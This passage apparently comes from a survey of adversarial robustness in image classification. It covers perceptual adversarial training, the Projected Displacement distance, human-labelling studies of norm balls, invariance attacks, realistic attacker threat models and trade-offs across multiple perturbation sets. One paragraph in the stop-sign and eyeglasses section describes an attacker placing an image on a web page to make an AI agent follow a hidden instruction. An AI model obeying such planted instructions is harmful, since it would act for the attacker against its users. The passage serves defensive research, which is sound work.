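### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses the usual min-max objective with an LPIPS ball as S(x). To save time, it generates training images with a shortened LPA that raises λ from 1 to 10 during a single run and skips the final projection. Skipping the projection leaves some images outside the ball, which does little harm in training, though it would be unacceptable in a test. Generating images this way takes only slightly longer than PGD with the same number of steps.

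Laidlaw and colleagues trained one version with AlexNet's distance and another with the distance given by the classifier's own activations. In the second version, the network could shrink its own ball by making its activations more sensitive, without classifying any better. Testing with a fixed AlexNet prevents this from inflating the LPA results.

The tests used AutoAttack for the L-infinity and L2 balls, stAdv for deformations, Laidlaw and Feizi's colour attack and, on ImageNet-100 only, an attack that alters an image's JPEG frequency coefficients. Union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all of these attacks, which do not include LPA. The first table gives results for CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255 for L-infinity and 1 for L2, twice the usual L2 radius.

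| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | stAdv | Colour | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Against the worst of all four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
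| PAT, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | stAdv | Colour | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
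| PAT, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

On ImageNet-100, an ordinarily trained network had an accuracy of 89.1% on clean images, 2.4% under the colour attack and zero under every other attack. Union accuracy was 12.3% with L2 training and 32.5% with PAT, which did not train on any of the five attacks. On CIFAR-10, PAT with the network's own distance had a union accuracy only half a point higher than training on the worst of all four attacks, but took a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version gained another six points of union accuracy but lost about eleven points of clean accuracy.

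According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the gains arise because attacks that are about equally visible have similar LPIPS distances but very different L2 and L-infinity distances. One moderate LPIPS radius can therefore cover all of them, while a norm ball would need a very large radius.

PAT did not make the networks robust inside the LPIPS ball itself, since LPA left at most 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. Under stAdv on CIFAR-10, PAT did better than a network trained against stAdv, which had 53.9% accuracy. A network should be hard to beat on the attack it was trained against, so the stAdv network may have been trained poorly.

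### Attacks on the distance itself

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, object that every neural perceptual distance is itself vulnerable to adversarial attacks. An attack can find an invisible change that raises d above ε, so that S(x) wrongly excludes the changed image, or an obvious change that keeps d small, so that S(x) contains an image with another label.

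The human study is only a partial test of the second error. It included images from perceptual PGD and LPA, which search inside the LPIPS ball, and LPIPS still tracked what people noticed. But both attacks search for classifier errors, whereas a full test would need to search for the most visible change at a given LPIPS distance.

Scaling the activations creates one such blind spot. In a network of convolutions and ReLU units without constant terms, halving an image's brightness halves every activation, and step 1 of the LPIPS calculation cancels the difference. The dimmed copy is at distance zero from the image, as it was under Wong and colleagues' original Wasserstein distance. Real networks have constant terms, so the cancellation is not exact.

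Muthukumar and colleagues cite several distances designed to resist attack. E-LPIPS (2019) combines many random transformations of the images, while R-LPIPS and LipSim, both from 2023, are meant to be robust, LipSim provably so. A common way to prove robustness is to bound the Lipschitz constant L of φ, so that a change of L2 length r can raise d by at most Lr. This limits the first error but not the second, because a network that gives every image the same activations satisfies any Lipschitz bound while putting all images at distance zero. To prevent the second error, φ must change by some minimum amount whenever the correct label changes, so the distance has to depend on labels.

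### Projected Displacement

Projected Displacement, Muthukumar and colleagues' own distance, does depend on labels. They call a direction u unsafe at x if moving straight from x along u eventually reaches a valid image with another correct label. Let b(u) be the distance to the first label change in that direction. The threat of a change δ is

threat(x, δ) = maximum over unsafe directions u of max(0, δ · u) / b(u).

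The dot product δ · u measures how far δ moves along u, and dividing it by b(u) gives this as a fraction of the distance to the label change. Any change that alters the correct label must point in an unsafe direction u and go further than b(u), so its threat is above 1. The set of changes with threat at most 1 therefore contains none that alter the correct label.

However, this set also excludes some harmless changes. Suppose x lies in an infinite plane, at distance a from a straight line where another class begins. Moving parallel to the line never changes the label. But a direction u at an angle θ to the line has b(u) = a/sin θ, and a parallel move of length s has a component of s cos θ in that direction. The ratio of this component to b(u) is s sin θ cos θ / a, which is largest at 45°, where it equals s/(2a). The set therefore excludes any parallel move longer than 2a.

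Computing the exact threat requires knowing the correct label of every possible image. Muthukumar and colleagues approximate it with training images x̃ whose labels differ from that of x. They take the direction from x to each x̃ and assume that the label changes halfway, which gives

threat(x, δ) = maximum over selected x̃ of max(0, δ · (x̃ − x)) / (½‖x̃ − x‖₂²).

Let x = (0.3, 0.4) be an image with two pixels, and let A = (0.9, 0.4) and B = (0.6, 0.8) be training images with other labels. A is 0.6 from x and B is 0.5 away, so we assume the label changes at a distance of 0.3 toward A and 0.25 toward B. All three perturbations in the table have an L2 length of 0.2.

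| Change δ | Value for A | Value for B | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.12, 0.16) | 0.12/0.3 = 0.40 | 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (0.16, −0.12) | 0.16/0.3 = 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| (−0.12, −0.16) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first change points directly toward B and the third directly away from it. No norm can distinguish them, because a norm gives δ and −δ the same size.

### Half-spaces and projection

The condition threat(x, δ) ≤ ε requires δ · u ≤ ε · b(u) for every selected direction u. Each inequality defines a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The perturbation set is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is convex. At ε = 1, each boundary lies midway between x and a selected x̃, so the set contains exactly the images that are at least as close to x, in L2 distance, as to any selected x̃. A smaller ε shrinks the set towards x without changing its shape.

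ImageNet has too many training images to use them all. For each class, Muthukumar and colleagues start with a random image and repeatedly add the one least similar to those already chosen, measuring similarity by the angle between the pixel vectors. They stop at 50 images per class, which gives 49,950 directions for each x and requires storing about 7.5 billion numbers. Because they choose images for variety, they can miss the differently labelled image closest to x, which might have restricted the perturbation set most.

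Projecting onto a single half-space has a simple formula:

δ ← δ − max(0, δ · u − ε · b(u)) · u.

To project δ onto the whole set, Muthukumar and colleagues repeatedly project onto the half-space that is violated most. This gives a point in the set, but not necessarily the one nearest to δ, so it is not the exact projection they describe. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.5 and δ = (0.3, 0.1), projecting for A and then for B gives (0.123, 0.064), which is 0.181 from δ. The nearest point in the set is (0.15, 0.044), at a distance of 0.160. Their faster method, which multiplies δ by ε/threat(x, δ), gives (0.144, 0.048). At a distance of 0.164, this is closer to δ than the result of the repeated projections.

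### Corruptions and label-changing edits

In the conference version, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar and colleagues compare four changes to a photograph of a rose hip, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255. The threat was 0.38 for a change in colour saturation, 0.82 for noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for a change that altered the label. The threat for motion blur was above 1 even though the blur did not change the label.

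They also applied 30 kinds of corruption at five severities to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they used DreamSim, a newer perceptual distance fine-tuned on human similarity judgements. They set the limit for each distance at about half its average value for label-changing edits, which gave limits of 1 for Projected Displacement, 0.5 for L-infinity and 0.25 for DreamSim. Projected Displacement and DreamSim separated most corruptions from the label-changing edits, but L-infinity did not. Noise and blur generally had a low threat, while severe weather and digital corruptions had a high one. The table gives values for one lionfish photograph at high severity.

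| Change | L-infinity | Projected Displacement | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Occlusion by a chequerboard | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Occlusion by spatter | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |
| Label-changing edit | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |

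The large test was easy because each label-changing edit replaced the whole photograph with another. Replacing x with one of the selected images gives a threat of at least 2 by construction. The test does not show whether the distance assigns a high threat to a small edit that changes the label, such as closing the gaps in a 3 to make an 8.

### Dependence on pixels and training images

At ε = 1, Projected Displacement is a nearest-neighbour rule based on L2 distance, so it has the same weaknesses as L2. In the six-pixel example from the first section, x is the mark (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Suppose the only selected image with another label is the all-black strip, labelled "blank". Moving the mark by one pixel has a threat of 2, the same as erasing it, because the moved mark is closer to the black strip than to x. The grey strip with 0.5 everywhere has a threat of exactly 1, so the set includes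 it although its label is also "blank". Adding the grey strip to the selected images would remove it from the set, but adding images can never bring the moved mark into the set.

Noise has a low threat, even when it hides the picture, because it moves a photograph only slightly along any fixed direction. If every value in an ImageNet photograph changes randomly with standard deviation σ, the change has an L2 length of about 388σ but typically moves the photograph only about σ along any such direction. This ignores the effect of clipping values to the pixel range. Brightening, by contrast, moves a photograph systematically towards brighter ones, some of which have other labels. Muthukumar and colleagues say that their distance is not meant to rank harmless changes by how visible they are or to detect images unlike the training data.

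Extra annotations can correct some of these errors. One variant counts only the pixels inside a mask of the object, which reduced the threat of a change to the background from 1.4 to 0 and raised the threat of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. Another shortens b(u) in directions that lead to a similar class, such as from one breed of dog to another, so a classifier does not have to keep the same label for changes as large in those directions.

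Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six ImageNet models from RobustBench on changes that satisfy both an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and a threat limit. Adding the threat limit raised accuracy from 25% to 32% for the best model and from 4% to 17% for the weakest. They take this as a sign that the threat limit removes unsafe changes. However, their definition also sets the threat limit to 16/255, or about 0.06, which is far below the threshold of 1. A change within the L-infinity limit can reach a threat of 1 only if the root-mean-square difference between x and some selected photograph is at most 32/255 per value. Most of the changes they removed were therefore probably safe by their own measure.

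The attack was also weak because Muthukumar and colleagues ran AutoAttack for the L-infinity ball and projected the results onto the smaller set, instead of searching that set directly. The higher accuracies are therefore loose upper bounds. The researchers acknowledge that adapted attacks often give lower and more accurate figures, and they invite others to develop such attacks and training methods for their set.

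## What the sets wrongly include and what they leave out

Muthukumar and colleagues used distances to training images to estimate where the correct label changes. Asking people is more direct, and researchers have done so mainly for norm balls.

As early as 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* called the L-infinity norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice" for measuring visible change, because what people notice also depends on how many pixels change. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a limit such as ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε is necessary and whether it is sufficient for two images to look alike. It is necessary if every image that looks like x satisfies it, and sufficient if every image that satisfies it looks like x. If the limit is not necessary, the set leaves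 out attacks, and if it is not sufficient, the set may include images whose correct label differs from that of x.

Small rotations and shifts show that an image can keep its meaning without staying within a small Lp distance of the original. Sharif and colleagues measured two of Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 examples, a dog and a horse that still look like a dog and a horse. In both images, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.8, and some value had changed by at least 0.87.

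### Asking people what they see

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online. Each person chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool a network while keeping their appearance, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool both the network and people. The study used two networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity attacks.

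For MNIST, a researcher made the images meant to mislead people by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output. For CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues used gradient attacks to produce both kinds of altered image, steering the attacks towards high or low structural similarity, a standard measure of perceived image quality. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

| Data and limit | Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
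|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

On MNIST, people identified the digit correctly 97% of the time after some changes and 3% after others, even though both altered about the same number of pixels. The number of changed pixels is therefore almost useless for predicting whether the digit survives. Participants rated their confidence in their wrong answers at 4.2 on average. On CIFAR-10, confidence in the misleading images fell to about 3, which suggests that many of them had become unclear rather than clearly showing something else.

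The L2 radius of 6 used on CIFAR-10 is twelve times the usual 0.5, and the L-infinity radius of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds, so their study does not settle whether the usual balls contain images that people would label differently from the original.

How visible an L2 change is also depends on the size of the image. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) mentions pilot data in which people could not detect an L2 change of 5. If the photographs had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, that change averages 3.3/255 per value, while an L2 change of 6 on a CIFAR-10 image averages about 28/255.

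### Invariance attacks

An invariance attack changes what a person sees without changing the model's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for such changes inside norm balls.

A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust on every image it classifies correctly, but its output never changes when the correct label does. A more useful classifier rounds each pixel of an MNIST digit to black or white, with the threshold at 0.5, before classifying it. If an attacker adds grey strokes of brightness 0.45 that turn a 1 into a 4, a person sees a 4, but the rounding erases the strokes and the classifier still outputs 1. The altered image lies in the L-infinity ball of radius 0.45 around the original, where the rounding had seemed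 to be a strong defence.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended this work with a larger set of attacks. Their automatic attack doesn't use the model at all:

1. Take a test digit x and all training digits with a different label.
2. Rotate and shift each training digit slightly, which preserves its label, and keep the version closest to x.
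3. Change x towards that digit as far as the norm allows. Under L0, sort the differing pixels into clusters and copy only some of them, for example those that turn an 8 into a 3.

One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

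| Limit | Automatic attack | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 25 pixels changed | 55% | not reported |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues' radius of 0.3 for MNIST therefore allows changes that turn roughly a quarter of the test images into a different digit. At 0.4, a person with an image editor can usually make such a change. These rates are lower bounds, since a better attack or a more patient editor might succeed on more images.

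Tramèr and colleagues then took the images whose label had changed for people and counted how often several networks agreed with the new label.

| Network | L0 | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, a defence that uses black-and-white images | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The ordinary network also missed many of the new digits, so robust training did not cause the whole problem, but every robust network did worse. Each L-infinity figure is based on a few dozen images at most, so small differences between the networks mean little. In a separate experiment, agreement with people fell as the training radius rose. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

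One network provably keeps the correct label on 87% of MNIST test images under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 examples that Tramèr and colleagues generated automatically at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but if a change within that radius turns a covered image into a different digit, the proof guarantees that the network will mislabel the changed image.

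### Why a large radius forces errors

These figures allow a rough count of the guaranteed mistakes. Suppose a model keeps the original label throughout the ball around a share r of test images, and a share q of the balls contain an image whose true label differs from the original. Then both conditions hold for at least a share r + q − 1 of the test images, and the model misclassifies some image in the ball around each of them.

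For the certified network, r is 87% and q is about 88%, so at least 75% of test digits have such a mistake nearby. For Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at radius 0.3, q is about 26% and r is at most 89.3%, the lowest accuracy in their attacks. If r is close to that bound, at least about 15% of digits have such a mistake nearby. Both values of q come from only 50 digits, so they could easily be off by several points. A model that agreed with people everywhere could reach a robust accuracy of only about 74% at radius 0.3, so a higher score would suggest that the model disagrees with people on some perturbed digits.

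Tramèr and colleagues' general argument concerns the smallest change that gives x another correct label. Call its size ε*(x).

- If ε is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains an image with another label. A model that keeps its answer over the whole ball gets that image wrong.
- If ε is smaller than ε*(x), robustness over the ball does not force this error. But it also gives no protection for images outside the ball, including any that still show the same thing as x.

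A distance is misaligned with the labels if some image with the same label as x is further from x than some image with a different label, as in the six-pixel example from the first section.

Goodfellow's (2018) slides, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, show a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that differ in 91 pixels, with an L1 distance of 19.9, an L2 distance of 3.21 and an L-infinity distance of 0.996. Lightening half of the 7 image's pixels by 0.25 leaves a grainy but readable 7, but it changes 392 pixels, with an L1 distance of 98 and an L2 distance of about 4.9. By pixel count, L1 and L2, the 9 is closer to the original 7 than the grainy 7 is. L-infinity ranks them correctly, at 0.25 for the grainy 7 and 0.996 for the 9, which is one of Goodfellow's reasons for preferring it. The hand-made digits show that L-infinity also fails once the radius reaches 0.3.

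Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a distance with no misalignment is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, the nearest labelled example would always have the right label, so copying that label would classify every image correctly. This result limits every replacement for the norms, including Projected Displacement. It does not rule out useful approximations, because the proof only covers distances that are right about every possible image.

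The argument is stronger for radii above ε*(x), where the error is certain. At smaller radii, the model may or may not fail on images outside the ball, and other training could prevent such failures. The finding that even small training radii increase invariance errors is experimental and comes from one simple dataset.

A model can learn to ignore changes that turn one MNIST digit into another and still do well on test images, because MNIST strokes are nearly white and the background is nearly black. Two digits with different labels usually differ by almost 1 at some pixel, so the L-infinity balls of radius 0.4 around them do not overlap, and the model can give every point in a ball the same label without misclassifying the training images. The model can also use features that happen to predict the label in this dataset but that people don't use to recognise digits. For example, the number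 of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good guide to whether an MNIST digit is an 8.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts by rotating and shifting the training digits before adding the L-infinity perturbation. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues studied MNIST because no other image dataset had strongly robust models. They expected the same problem on photographs and cited earlier results at large radii. A change of 32/255 can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another, and on ImageNet a change of 16/255, four times the usual radius, can make a cat look like a patterned shower curtain.

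Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the usual CIFAR-10 radius in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their network leads RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 test with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. They collected the 2,629 images it failed on under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the people then labelled the originals.

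The labellers classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25 percentage points less than for the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if two of its four labellers were right, or if one was right with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. The other 61% showed nothing clear.

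If people classified all 7,371 images that the network got right correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The study is small, and all three people were on the research team. They also misread about a tenth of the original images, so some of the 727 may have been unreadable before the attack. The true count could also be higher than 727, because AutoAttack searched for errors by the network. A search for changes that mislead people might find label-changing members around many more images.

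Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from model size and the amount and quality of training data. Predicted accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect training images. The match with the human estimate is suggestive, but the 90% figure is a long extrapolation, and the human estimate depends on three people and the assumption about the 7,371 images.

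Even so, most of the network's failures at 8/255 are real, since 1,902 of the 2,629 attacked images were still valid. These account for about 19 percentage points of error on the benchmark. The invalid share will probably grow as models improve, because faint noise is enough to fool an ordinary network, but an attack on a very robust one may have to change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which images made by attacking robust networks misled people more easily.

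### What attackers need

The human studies concern images that should not be in the set. Judging what is missing from it requires knowing what attackers would do. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic example of each of their five situations from the first section.

| What the attacker must submit | Example | Is there an original image x? |
|---|---|---|
| A change that nobody can detect | none found | yes |
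| Any change that preserves the content | Posting compromising pictures of a particular person despite a filter | yes |
| Any input that looks real | Getting a banned person past face-recognition cameras while guards watch | no |
| Any input with the required content | Spam, or malware that still works | no |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | no |

Their main finding is the empty cell in the first row. A subtle change can help an attacker escape notice for longer or deny the attack more easily. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from another image. Yet more than fifty papers on defences gave the attacker a random test image and allowed only changes within a small norm ball.

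Several of those papers mention practical dangers, such as a bank machine that misreads the amount on a cheque. Gilmer and colleagues reply that cheque fraud already exists without machine learning, and that a bank clerk who compares the image with the transaction would reverse the payment. A driver could alter a number plate so that only a traffic camera misreads it, but a spray that overexposes the photograph would be simpler and also stop a human reviewer from reading the plate.

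This argument rests on examples collected in 2018, and a single good counterexample would fill the first row. It still puts the burden on the defender to name a situation in which an attacker must stay inside the proposed set.

### Stop signs and eyeglasses

The best-known physical attack put stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier misread it. Gilmer and colleagues describe the stickers as far from subtle. The closest norm-based set is an L0 ball with a large radius, because the stickers cover a limited part of the sign but can have any colour. Even a 5 × 5 pixel sticker moves a CIFAR-10 image outside the usual L2 and L-infinity balls.

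The setting did not require that limit. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs over. A sticker may stay in place longer than a bag, so the attack has some use, but a classifier that withstands stickers would solve only a small part of the problem.

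In another attack, printed eyeglass frames made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. The perturbation set contains every pattern that fits on the frames. Gilmer and colleagues ask who else is at the checkpoint, because that determines what the attacker can wear. If a guard compares the visitor with the photograph the system retrieves, the glasses fail and the attacker needs a mask good enough to fool both the guard and the system. If nobody is watching, the attacker can wear anything. Patterns on eyeglass frames are the right set only if a guard watches for odd behaviour but doesn't compare faces.

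*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) lists eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects as attacks that are hard even to specify mathematically. A sticker's printed pattern is fixed, but its size, angle and lighting change in every camera frame. The attacker has to choose one pattern that works across many images, but S(x) describes the changes to only one.

The same questions apply to an AI agent that reads and acts on web pages. Suppose an attacker puts a picture on a page to make the agent follow a hidden instruction. A test that starts from a stock photograph and allows pixel changes of up to 8/255 makes sense only if the attacker has to keep that photograph. An attacker who controls the page can use any picture, and it only has to look ordinary if a person checks the page. The small ball would fit better if the attacker could alter someone else's picture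 and the owner would notice a visible change.

### Norm balls as a minimal test

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solution would also apply to harder problems. Scoring requires no new labels, because every altered image in the ball keeps the original's label. Jacobsen and colleagues criticize norm balls but still call robustness in them "a useful benchmark task".

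Scoring requires no new labels, but finding the worst member of the ball is NP-hard in general. By 2018, later attacks had shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than reported. This difficulty is also a reason to study the toy problem, because if researchers could not measure robustness reliably in a set with such simple rules, they had little reason to trust their measurements in a more complicated one.

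The ball is a useful minimal test only for attackers who can make the small changes it contains. Someone who uploads image files can make them, because they control every pixel, but someone who has to go through a camera usually can't.

The failures also have to be real errors, so the ball must be small enough that no change within it alters the correct label. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a score of 0% or 50% clearly shows a weak model. Above roughly 90%, by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate, a higher score may mean that the model ignores changes people can see.

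High accuracy on one perturbation set is weak evidence of robustness on larger sets. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, then the strongest known in its L-infinity ball, with changes that leave the digit readable. When the attacker could change only background pixels, but by any amount, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single random line across the image also caused an error, after a median of six tries. The network had never trained on such images, so these failures are unsurprising, but both attacks are easier to carry out than a precise change to every pixel.

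A model that is more robust to perturbations in the ball can also be easier to fool with unmodified images. Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who submits such images until the model gets one wrong. This takes 20 images on average against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% clean accuracy, but about eight against Mądry and colleagues' robust network, which has 87.3%.

Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with the others about how much this matters. He argues that security depends on how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models, and FGSM reliably produces such errors. He would weigh clean and robust accuracy by how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a robust model was worth its extra errors on clean images only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure assumes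 that all attackers stay inside the L-infinity ball.

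## Robustness against several sets and against unseen attacks

An attacker who fails inside one perturbation set can try another. Someone who uploads a picture could add faint noise, repaint a few pixels or tilt the whole image, and the defender has no say in which. If S₁(x), …, Sₙ(x) are the sets available to the attacker, the full set is their union:

S(x) = S₁(x) ∪ … ∪ Sₙ(x).

Union accuracy is the robust accuracy over this union, and average accuracy is the mean of the n separate robust accuracies. Suppose a model withstands S₁ on 70 of 100 images and S₂ on 60. Its average accuracy is 65%, but its union accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how many images it withstands both sets on. Union accuracy is the right measure against an attacker who can pick the set after seeing the image. Some papers use "union" differently. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, uses it for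 the average of L-infinity and L2 accuracy, which is always at least as high as union accuracy as defined here.

### A trade-off in a simple data model

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one model can be robust in several sets at once, and found a simple case in which none can. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input has two kinds of feature:

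- one strong feature x₀, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting y, but the sum of all the weak features has the same sign as y 97.7% of the time. The table compares a classifier that uses only x₀ with one that uses only this sum.

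| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, radius 0.04 | L1, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The L-infinity attacker moves every weak feature by 2η, which reverses their average but hardly affects x₀. The L1 attacker uses its whole budget to flip x₀, since the same budget would barely change the average of the weak features.

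No classifier avoids this conflict. After the L-infinity attack, an input with label +1 has the x₀ of a +1 input and the weak features of a −1 input. After the L1 attack, an input with label −1 has the same distribution. Either answer on such inputs is right in one case and wrong in the other, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%. Their average can't exceed 50%, which a classifier that always gives the same answer also achieves.

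A small shift can make x₀ useless to the classifier, as the L1 attack does. To show this, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and let x₀ vary a little around y. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction can bring any of 49 features to x₀'s usual place. L-infinity noise of 0.04 is too small to hide a value near 1, but the weak features have a standard deviation of 1, so such values are common among them. An attacker can therefore shift a misleading weak feature into x₀'s place, and the classifier can't reliably distinguish the real x₀ from its neighbours. A classifier that ignores every place x₀ can reach has to depend on weak features, which the L-infinity attack reverses. If x₀ can reach N places, the average error over the two sets is at least one half minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

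These results hold because perturbations from the two sets can turn examples of either label into the same inputs, so even a perfect observer could only guess. But people can usually still read a photograph that is slightly noisy or slightly tilted, and the theorem does not rule out a model that does the same. Tramèr and Boneh say that results on such simple distributions need not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice, though they suspect that current networks learn superficial features with similar properties.

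### The measured cost

To see whether real networks face a similar trade-off, they trained some networks, called specialists here, against one set and others against several. The radii on MNIST were 0.3 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1, and on CIFAR-10 they were 4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.8 for L1. Rotations and shifts had the same limits as in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments. The last column gives the lowest accuracy of any specialist on its own set. A single network that matched every specialist could reach this union accuracy if its failures on the different sets fell on the same inputs as much as possible.

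| Data | Sets | Best specialist, union accuracy | Trained on all sets, union accuracy | Without a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity, L2, L1 | 6.8% | 52.4% | 71.8% |
| MNIST | L-infinity, rotation and shift | 0.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, L1 | 53.1% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, rotation and shift | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% |

Training on all the sets helped a lot, but it lowered the score by 5 to 8 points in three of the four cases and by 19 points in the other.

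The 19-point loss on MNIST came partly from bad training. Networks trained against L-infinity attacks learn filters that ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an L2 or L1 attack has to push a pixel past 0.3 before the filter reacts, and until then the gradient doesn't indicate which pixel to choose. The network trained only against L-infinity attacks had 78.1% accuracy under L2 PGD but 14.0% under an attack that uses only the predicted labels. Networks trained on all three norms learned the same filters, because these also defeated the gradient attacks used in training.

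The CIFAR-10 networks trained on several sets had 100% accuracy on their training data, so they could satisfy both requirements on images they had seen, but they did not do so on new images. This suggests that the networks had difficulty generalising, rather than that they faced the unavoidable ambiguity of the simple model.

### Combined attacks

A union still assumes that the attacker uses only one set per image. Tramèr and Boneh also consider an attacker who combines two sets, using a share β of the budget for a change from S₁ and the remaining 1 − β for a change from S₂.

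For a linear classifier and two norm balls, an attacker gains nothing by splitting the budget between them. If the full L-infinity attack lowers the correct label's lead by A and the full L1 attack lowers it by B, an attack that uses a fraction β of the L-infinity budget and 1 − β of the L1 budget lowers it by βA + (1 − β)B, which is never more than the larger of A and B. This rule doesn't hold for shifts, because half the shift can do more than half the damage. After a short shift has moved x₀ out of place, the attacker can still add half the noise.

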